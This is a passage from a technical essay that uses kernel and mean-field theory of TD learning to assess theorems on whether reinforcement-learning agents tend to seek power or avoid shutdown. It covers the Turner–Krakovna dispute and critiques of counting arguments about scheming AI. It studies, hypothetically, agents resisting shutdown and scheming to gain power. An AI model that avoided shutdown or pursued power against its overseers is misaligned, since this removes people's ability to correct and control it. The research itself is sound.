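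When a next state is missing, the nonlinearity reaches the data themselves. Suppose the only transition leads from a state x with input (2, 1) to an unseen state with input (0, 4), and γ is 0.9. At the start, the kernel value between the two is 0.8 of the kernel value of x with itself, so the fixed-kernel answer is 3.57r, as in an earlier example. With w₀ = 1, the diagonal network learns:

| Reward r | Learned V(x) | V(x) divided by r |
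|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 127 | 1.27 |

The first coordinate of x is larger, so its coefficient grows faster, and its lead widens as the reward increases. For large rewards, nearly all the value in the network's estimate comes from the first coordinate. The next state has a zero there, so it gets hardly any value, and bootstrapping adds little. The network's implicit model of the environment therefore depends on the size of the reward, even when the data are otherwise the same.

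### Mean-field theory

Diagonal networks are simple enough to solve but unlike the networks that agents use. Mean-field theory describes feature learning in wide networks with one hidden layer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, applied it to TD learning. Their network is

Q(x) = (α/m) Σ σ(x; θᵢ)

where m is the number of neurons, θᵢ are the weights of neuron i, σ(x; θᵢ) is its output and α is a scale. Setting α = √m gives the kernel regime. If α stays fixed as m grows, each neuron contributes only about 1/m to the output, so the neurons have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width.

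There are too many neurons to follow one by one, so the theory follows their distribution, ρₜ. The value function is an average over this distribution, and so is the kernel:

K(x, x′; ρₜ) = ∫ ∇σ(x; θ)ᵀ ∇σ(x′; θ) dρₜ(θ)

As training moves the neurons, the kernel moves with them. Zhang and colleagues assume bounded inputs, bounded rewards, smooth neurons with bounded outputs, and data from the stationary distribution of a fixed policy. Let Q* be the solution of the Bellman equation after projection onto the functions that such networks can represent at α = 1. They proved that at the best moment up to time T, the mean squared error relative to Q* is at most

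D/(2(1 − γ)T) + C/((1 − γ)α)

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 5D/T + 10C/α, where D measures how far the neurons' initial distribution is from one that represents Q*, and the constant C depends partly on D and on the bound on the rewards.

On this basis they describe the learned representation as converging to the optimal one. The second term limits that claim, because more training does not reduce it and it vanishes only as α grows. But the same analysis shows that the neurons' distribution moves by a distance of order 1/α, so the guarantee is tightest where the features change least. The guarantee also covers only the best moment in training, and an engineer would not know when that was. A finite network adds another error term, which shrinks with width but contains a factor that grows exponentially with training time.

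Settai replaces the best moment with the last one, for a version of TD learning with two additions: random noise of strength τ in every update, and a penalty of weight λ on the squared size of the weights. With a frozen target, the noise and the penalty would pull the distribution of neurons towards a single optimum at some rate ρτ. In TD learning that optimum moves, because the network supplies its own target. If L measures how sensitive the optimum is to changes in the network, training converges exponentially to a unique distribution whenever

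ρτ > L

Settai also gives a sufficient condition for this: λ exceeds L plus the largest possible TD error times the largest curvature of a neuron's output. L does not depend on the rewards, but the largest TD error does, so the condition requires a stronger penalty when rewards are larger.

The penalty and noise also bias the values. If the network can represent the true value function with a suitable distribution of neurons, the mean squared error is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the divergence of that distribution from a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. Lowering the noise level τ does not bring this bound to zero, because the divergence grows as τ shrinks. The product of τ and the divergence approaches λ/2 times the mean squared size of the weights, and the explicit condition keeps λ above a threshold.

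A penalty of this kind kept the map linear in the kernel regime. In the mean-field regime it generally does not. At Settai's equilibrium, the density of neurons with weights θ is proportional to

exp( [E[δ(s) σ(s; θ)] − λ‖θ‖²/2] / τ )

where δ(s) is the TD error at state s. The rewards enter through the errors in the exponent, so changing them reshapes the distribution nonlinearly. The bound on each neuron's output also limits the value function, which therefore cannot keep growing in proportion to the rewards.

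Both results measure error on the states that the policy visits. Neither covers a mean-field network's predictions on other states, where the diagonal network departed furthest from the linear map.

### Experiments on finite networks

Lyle and colleagues measured how learned features change the spread of an update from one state to another. They took a trained network and a set of transitions, performed one optimiser step on transition i, and recorded how much the value changed at each state j. Repeating this for every i gave a matrix, whose rank, ignoring negligible components, they called the update rank. For a tabular value function, the matrix is diagonal and has full rank. If the value function had only one parameter, shared by all states, the rows of the matrix would be proportional and its rank would be 1. For plain gradient descent, the matrix is approximately the neural tangent kernel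 times the step sizes and errors. For optimisers with momentum or adaptive steps, the matrix can differ considerably from this product.

Deep Q-networks trained on Atari games started with a low update rank, so an update in one state changed the values in many others. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose markedly after about 5 million frames, and the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. In networks trained without any reward, the rank stayed low. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to showing that the kernel depends on the reward. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, however, because the agents collected their own data, and an agent without rewards learns a different policy and sees different states.

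In a second experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, using ten levels per game. They compared PPO, where the policy and the value function share a network, with DAAC, which separates them. DAAC's value network had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and removing the value loss from the policy's network clearly lowered that network's rank in several games. Training on TD targets therefore seems to make a network treat states separately, which is consistent with the earlier finding that TD learning fits the least smooth parts of a value function first.

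Earlier targets also affect what a network predicts between its training states. When Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function, the networks interpolated badly between the training states. In the kernel regime, earlier targets on the same states no longer affect the learned function once a network has fitted the new ones, because that function depends only on the initial function, the kernel and the new targets. Bad interpolation caused by pre-training therefore suggests that pre-training changed the kernel.

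As a remedy, the researchers used distillation, training a fresh network to reproduce the outputs of a trained one. On four Atari games, the distilled networks chose actions more consistently when the researchers added noise to the inputs or blended two observations. With full coverage and a fixed kernel, a fresh network trained on the final values would make the same average predictions everywhere as the original. The improvement is therefore further evidence against a fixed kernel, although incomplete training could also contribute.

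*Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) computed the neural tangent kernel of agents every 10,000 environment steps, each time on 256 observations and actions. It compared the matrices from early, midway and late in training for several activation functions and initialisations, using one random seed. Such snapshots can show how much a kernel changes, but showing that the reward caused the change would also require runs with different rewards on the same data.

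*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that random initialisation gives an overparameterised network a kernel of full rank with probability 1, but that reinforcement learning removes this guarantee. The data and targets keep changing, so each new stage of learning starts from a network that earlier stages have already shaped. A loss of full rank, like the falling feature rank that Kumar and colleagues found, could rule out the one case in which feature learning is harmless. The rising update rank in Atari need not contradict the finding of Kumar and colleagues, because feature rank is measured on the outputs of the last hidden layer and update rank on the effects of whole optimiser steps.

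Other experiments ask whether methods derived from the wide limit still work at ordinary widths. Zanger and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimate on GoToDoor, the grid task with coloured doors described earlier. An agent could reject four of six tasks before each attempt. The networks were 512 neurons wide, and training used mini-batches, target networks and greedy next actions, none of which the theorem covers. The average returns were:

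| How the agent chose which tasks to reject | 5 × 5 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Disagreement among 3 networks | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Disagreement among 35 networks | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| Zanger and colleagues' single model | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

The single model was about as useful as an ensemble of 35, as expected from its equivalence to an ensemble in the wide limit. When Zanger and colleagues varied the width, the returns of their method changed in much the same way as those of the ensemble and the standard agent. This suggests that the practical benefit persists when networks learn features. It is weaker evidence that the kernel formula still holds, because the return depends mainly on which tasks look most uncertain. If the kernel changes during training, every value could change while the ranking of tasks by uncertainty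 stays the same. Zanger and colleagues note that kernel analysis of this kind usually does not capture feature learning.

St-Arnaud and colleagues used their closed form to guide exploration in DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They added rewards for subgoals. An optimisation program searched for state-action pairs with extreme values under the kernel formula and added new ones to the agent's data. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, the program had raised the average score of a standard deep Q-network from 0.0 to 0.10. A variant that chooses actions with a softmax improved from 0.74 to 1.02, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22. In a separate experiment, the closed form replaced the network. Its training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and soon fell back to near zero. The first experiment shows that the formula can be used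 to find useful data, and the second shows that its training is stable. Neither experiment compares the formula's predictions with the values a finite network learns.

Settai's illustration comes closest to the conditions of the linear theory. It used fixed policies from pretrained agents on simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout, 16,384 fixed transitions per game, and a network of 4,096 neurons in mean-field scaling. All the methods started from the same weights and made 200,000 updates on the full dataset. On Asterix, the TD error of the unregularised network fell and then rose again, and the penalty prevented the rise. On Breakout, training was stable without the penalty. Settai did not estimate ρ or L, so the runs illustrate the convergence condition but do not verify it.

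### How to test additivity directly

None of these experiments tests whether the learned values are linear in the reward. Ranks, returns and losses can change or stay the same for other reasons. A direct test would be to train three copies of one network on the same transitions, one each with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₁ + r₂, and compare their learned values.

A fourth copy should train with all rewards set to zero, to remove the offset that comes from the initial weights. Write f[r] for the function that the network learns from rewards r. The quantity to measure is

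G(x) = f[r₁ + r₂](x) − f[r₁](x) − f[r₂](x) + f[0](x)

If the kernel is constant, the four offsets cancel and G is zero at every input and training time. Without the fourth run, the earlier example network with an offset of −0.26 would appear to violate additivity by 0.26, even though its response to the reward is exactly linear.

All four runs need the same initial weights, batch order, next actions in the targets and number of updates, and they should use plain gradient descent. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so doubling every error hardly changes the step. This would break additivity even with a constant kernel, and so would clipping the rewards or gradients. To check the set-up, one can replace the network with its linear approximation at the initial weights. Any G that remains must then come from something other than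 feature learning.

Under full coverage, a network trained to convergence passes the test on its training data however much its kernel moves. The test is informative on held-out states, states whose successors are missing from the data, and any state well before convergence. Repeating it at several widths would help to identify the cause. G should shrink as the network gets wider in the standard parameterisation, but may not in mean-field scaling. Larger rewards should make the failure of additivity worse. In the diagonal network with w₀ = 1, multiplying the rewards by 100 raises it from 1% to 72% of the reward.

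Settai's set-up would need few changes, because it already has a fixed policy, fixed transitions, shared initial weights, plain full-batch updates and a separate evaluation set. One could split the recorded rewards at random into two vectors that add up to the original, and run the unregularised version four times. Training is unstable on Asterix, but the comparison is valid at any training time, so it could be made before the error starts to rise.

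Testing additivity requires more than one pair of reward vectors, because a nonlinear map can satisfy additivity on one pair by accident. In the sparse example, (1, 0), (2, 0) and their sum (3, 0) all give a value of 0 at the unseen input, so the first two vectors satisfy additivity exactly, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) violate it as badly as any pair of that size can.

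## What does this say about whether reinforcement learning can be retargeted towards power-seeking?

The counting theorem applies only to training processes that a designer can redirect by permuting the reward. Turner and Tadepalli use examples from an Atari game to argue that reinforcement learning will fit this description better as algorithms improve. The kernel analysis supports part of the argument, because wider data and longer training bring the learned values closer to the exact ones. But an agent with exact values is not always easy to redirect, and an agent that is easier to redirect does not always seek more power.

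### Keys and swords in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains one key, which the player needs to get out. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a designer who rewards the agent at the end of each episode for the items it holds, for example 2 for a key and 5 for a sword. The designer can change only the weights on these four types of item. Leaving the first room stands in for seeking power, because far more outcomes are possible outside it.

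A standard deep Q-network (DQN) scored zero on this game in published experiments, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. It therefore would have observed only zero rewards for any choice of weights. Training would go the same way whether a sword was worth 5 or 500, so no permutation of the weights can make this agent leave the room.

Now suppose a better algorithm lets the agent explore three more rooms and learn to fetch a sword. If the agent has to choose between a key and a sword, and their weights are positive and different, it stays in the first room only when the key is worth more. Swapping the two weights then sends it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli also allow this agent to finish with both items. In that case leaving is best for all positive weights, so the swap doesn't change whether it leaves.

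They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores such games much better, to be even more retargetable. They prove that for an idealised agent that always obtains the most valuable set of items, at least three times as many permutations of positive weights make it leave the first room as make it stay.

A smaller example shows how exploration produces retargetability. An agent has five actions with fixed rewards, explores at random with probability ε, and after T trials keeps the action with the highest estimate. Turner and Tadepalli show that it ends up with the best action with probability at least

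1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

For ε = 0.1, this is 22% after 10 trials and 92% after 100. With enough trials, the agent chooses whichever option the designer rewards most.

The number of trials needed depends on how hard an outcome is to reach. In another of Turner's examples, two of a trillion actions lead to one outcome, and the rest are split between two others. An agent that tries 100 actions at random has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of finding the rare outcome, so moving the highest reward there will almost never redirect it. Many ways of gaining power may be rare in this sense. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly argued that the agents of the time were not dangerous because they could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes.

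### The same argument in terms of M

For the DQN agent, the observed reward vector r is zero, so Mr is zero for any kernel. If the network were infinitely wide, its average values would be zero everywhere, and any preference between actions would come from its random initial weights.

Let α be the vector of item weights, and let row i of a matrix F count the items that the agent is paid for on transition i. The rewards are then r = Fα, and the comparison between two actions becomes

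d·r = (Fᵀd)·α

The decision vector Fᵀd has only four entries, one per item. The sword's entry is zero for an agent that has never ended an episode with a sword. Once the agent has done so, the entry can be nonzero, and the sword's reward weight can affect the agent's choices.

Turner and Tadepalli give a harder case, in which the designer gives a reward of 1 for the initial state and 0 elsewhere, then swaps the initial state's reward with the reward for finishing the game. Before the swap, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay in the initial state. After the swap, an agent that has never finished the game observes only zero reward, so it learns neither to stay nor to leave.

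As the agent explores, observed transitions also replace the kernel-based estimates of them, until the kernel no longer affects the final values on the data. This result from the formulas is consistent with Turner and Tadepalli.

They also conjecture that if a decision process approaches one with a counting tendency as training continues, then under mild conditions the tendency appears after a finite time, and the effect of random initialisation washes out. In the kernel regime with full coverage, both statements hold within any single orbit that has no ties. But no single training time works for every orbit. In the earlier example where death's kernel value with itself is 3 and each fruit's is 1, death wins four of the six arrangements until the following times:

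| Rewards | Death wins four of six until |
|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | t ≈ 0.48 |
| 10, 9, 0 | t ≈ 2.29 |
| 10, 9.9, 0 | t ≈ 4.61 |

The time grows without limit as the two highest rewards approach each other. The conjecture therefore needs an extra condition here, such as a minimum relative gap between rewards. Without full coverage, the effect of the initial weights may not fade at all.

### Why better training need not mean more power-seeking

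Exploring more rooms may not be enough if the data are uneven. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge will probably collect many more keys than swords, because the first key is close to the start. Suppose its data contain a hundred keys for every sword, and the kernel is the same size for each item and zero between them. The agent then learns the value of a key a hundred times as fast. With reward weights of 2 for a key and 5 for a sword, it prefers the key until t ≈ 0.51, where t is measured so that the error in the sword's value shrinks as e^(−t). With the weights swapped, it prefers the key throughout, so the swap doesn't change its preference until t ≈ 0.51. Sampling both items equally often would remove this delay.

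Discounting can have a similar effect that training doesn't remove. Turner and Tadepalli's designer gives the reward at the end of the episode, so both items have the same discount. Suppose instead that the agent gets the reward when it picks up an item, can take only one, and needs 300 more steps to reach the sword than the key. At γ = 0.99, the sword's reward then counts for about 5% as much as the key's. A sword reward of 5 is worth about 0.25, so the agent takes the key under either arrangement, even if its value estimates are exact.

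Wider exploration can also make survival less common. Suppose an agent in the Pac-Man example has tried both fruits but has never died, and death has kernel values of 0.2 with the cherry and 0.6 with the apple. If rewards of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, the agent's estimate for death is always below the reward of the better fruit, so it survives in all six arrangements. Once it has died and learned the reward for death, it survives in only four, because death has the highest reward in the other two. The designer can then redirect the agent towards death, which was impossible before.

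The result reverses if we subtract 50 from every reward. The estimate for death is then closer to zero than the reward of either fruit, so the agent that has never died chooses death in all six arrangements. An agent that has experienced death survives in four of them. Full coverage and long training move the number of arrangements in which the agent survives towards four, whether it starts above or below that. Better training can therefore make this agent more or less likely to survive, depending on which errors the training corrects.

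### Goals that fit the training rewards

Designers rarely train an agent on every situation it will meet. Krakovna and Kramar ask what a trained agent will do in a new situation, assuming it has learned a goal. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in its training states are optimal.

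They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". The two goals lead to different behaviour if the coin is somewhere else. In experiments where the coin was moved, agents trained this way ignored it and went to the end of the level.

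Krakovna and Kramar then apply the earlier swap to the goals in this set, exchanging the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can revisit. They assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any training state. If n states each have more than one expected discounted visit, then among the goals in each orbit that favour either shutdown or avoiding it, at least n/(n + 1) lead the agent to avoid it.

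The number n depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent first reaches a state on step 20 and then returns every 10 steps. The expected discounted number of visits to that state is about 0.2 for γ = 0.9 and 8.6 for γ = 0.99, so the state counts towards n only for γ = 0.99.

To turn this count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. When a wide value network is trained, the only randomness comes from the initial weights, not from a uniform draw over goals, so the probability of shutdown can be very different from the one their assumption gives.

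Suppose an agent can shut down or go to one of nine states that it can revisit, and has tried none of these ten options. Its only training state is worth 10 and has a kernel value of 0.5 with shutdown and 0.2 with each of the nine states. The ten options have kernel values of 1 with themselves and 0 with one another. Averaged over initialisations, the trained network's output is 5 for shutdown and 2 for each of the nine states. If the covariances of the initial outputs equal these kernel values, about 91% of trained networks choose shutdown. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, at most 10% would.

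If the training state has a value of only 0.1, the average values differ by 0.03 and the initial weights largely determine the outcome. About 10% of networks then choose shutdown, close to the limit from the count. A random draw can therefore be a reasonable model when the learned values are small compared with the initial outputs. The model also requires the options to have distinct inputs. If the nine alternatives had nearly identical inputs, they would have nearly identical values and behave like a single option, and about half the networks would choose shutdown.

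### The dispute over learned goals

In a public exchange about the result, Turner objected that real networks do not generalise as if they had drawn a goal at random. Turner's example was a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. In other mazes, the network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there. The training-compatible set barely constrains behaviour in those mazes, and most goals in it would not lead a mouse to seek cheese or go to that corner. Turner had predicted the network's behaviour from the idea that networks develop motivations related to whatever accompanied their rewards in training.

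Krakovna agreed that the random draw is a strong assumption and that the set does not predict in detail how a network generalises. But she replied that one can predict a tendency to seek power without predicting the particular goal. An agent might even pursue several of the compatible goals in different situations. She also said that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and not meant to cover language models.

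Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but thought that the assumptions were unlikely to hold. Another participant defended the result on the ground that a network need not contain an explicit reward function, as long as it behaves optimally for some reward function. For a greedy value network, this condition is too easy to meet. Given any estimates Q, define

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

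where the maximum is over next actions a′. The greedy policy is then optimal for r, because Q satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal values by construction. Even an untrained network has such a "goal". The existence of a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour therefore says nothing about what the agent will do in a new situation. Turner made a similar point in the exchange: one can nearly always find a reward function that explains behaviour afterwards, but the test is whether the assumption predicts it.

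Krakovna's reply could still succeed if the random-draw assumption is not too far off. Suppose a goal that favours shutdown is at most c times as likely as each of its n rearranged versions. Avoiding shutdown is then at least n/c times as likely as choosing it. With n = 9 and c = 3, the odds are at least three to one, but with c = 9 they are only guaranteed to be at least even. The counting argument therefore doesn't require exactly equal probabilities, but someone has to show that c is small compared with n.

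### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner has become much more critical of this work. When announcing the 2022 paper with Tadepalli, Turner still thought it was informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, and better suited to real training than the 2021 theorem on optimal policies. By 2023, in the exchange with Krakovna, Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) called both papers "irrelevant counting arguments".

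That essay mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will probably be schemers, which pretend to share our aims while planning to gain power, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner replies with the example of a network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Almost all functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong on most of the others, but the network learned to generalise. Kernel regression shows how this can happen. Infinitely many functions fit the training data, but a given kernel and dataset select one of them on average.

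Turner suggests that a better argument would measure the volume of parameter space that leads to each kind of behaviour, instead of counting functions. This is hard for networks in general. For infinitely wide value networks with a fixed policy and fixed data, we can calculate it from the Gaussian distribution of final values, as in the 91% and 10% figures for shutdown.

Turner also objects that people wrongly treat the reward as the agent's goal. In policy-gradient methods, Turner argues, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. This objection has less force for the agents in the kernel analysis, because a value network is trained to estimate future reward and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. But the estimates reliably reflect the training reward only where there are data. In agents with separate outputs for actions and values, the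 actions can also disagree with the value estimates, as they did in an earlier experiment on goal misgeneralisation that Turner cites.

Turner has not concluded that power-seeking is unlikely in all systems. In the 2023 exchange, Turner still considered it reasonably likely for other reasons. In the 2024 essay, Turner excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and considers people turning AI into agents for large-scale projects a real concern.

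### Permutations and the rewards that people write

The orbit of a reward vector contains many functions that no designer would choose. If every possible final screen in Montezuma's Revenge has its own reward, swapping two rewards may make one arrangement of the same items valuable and another worthless. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that typical functions like these would look like random noise to a person. With a separate reward for each screen, the guaranteed ratio for leaving the first room is very large, roughly the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't. If the reward is instead described more naturally, by four item weights, the guaranteed ratio is three, so the tendency survives but the guarantee is much weaker.

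*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that counting permutations is weak evidence of how an agent could easily have turned out. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not equally likely to have those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more permutations that favour a crime, but it hardly makes a crime more likely. In terms of the bound above, c may grow with n.

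Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. Developers could then apparently make agents safe just by adding harmless states. If a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as roughly equivalent to shutdown, their number is a poor guide to its behaviour.

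In the kernel analysis, the result depends on whether the agent has visited Dreamland. Under full coverage, an agent whose states have independently permuted rewards will enter Dreamland for most permutations, even if all the states look alike, because it learns each reward separately and one of the many states is likely to have a high one. This effect disappears if the designer gives the same reward for every sheep. If the agent has never visited Dreamland, it assigns similar estimates to similar states whatever their actual rewards, so adding more of them barely changes its choice.

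Counting also has a technical limit when training has random results. Suppose the three permutations of a reward lead to outcomes A, B and C with these probabilities:

| Permutation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A is more likely than B for two of the three permutations, B is more likely than C for two, and C is more likely than A for two. Comparing outcomes by which is more likely for most permutations can therefore produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

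Other objections concern the theorems' assumptions and their definition of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's final goals, in particular that it maximises, or was trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards. Value learning meets the training condition, but the counting theorem does not need it. Thorstad's objection to the definition of power is harder to answer. The 2021 paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent can seek that ability in order to benefit people. Avoiding shutdown is one way to keep options open, but it takes a further argument to show that an agent would disempower humanity to do so.
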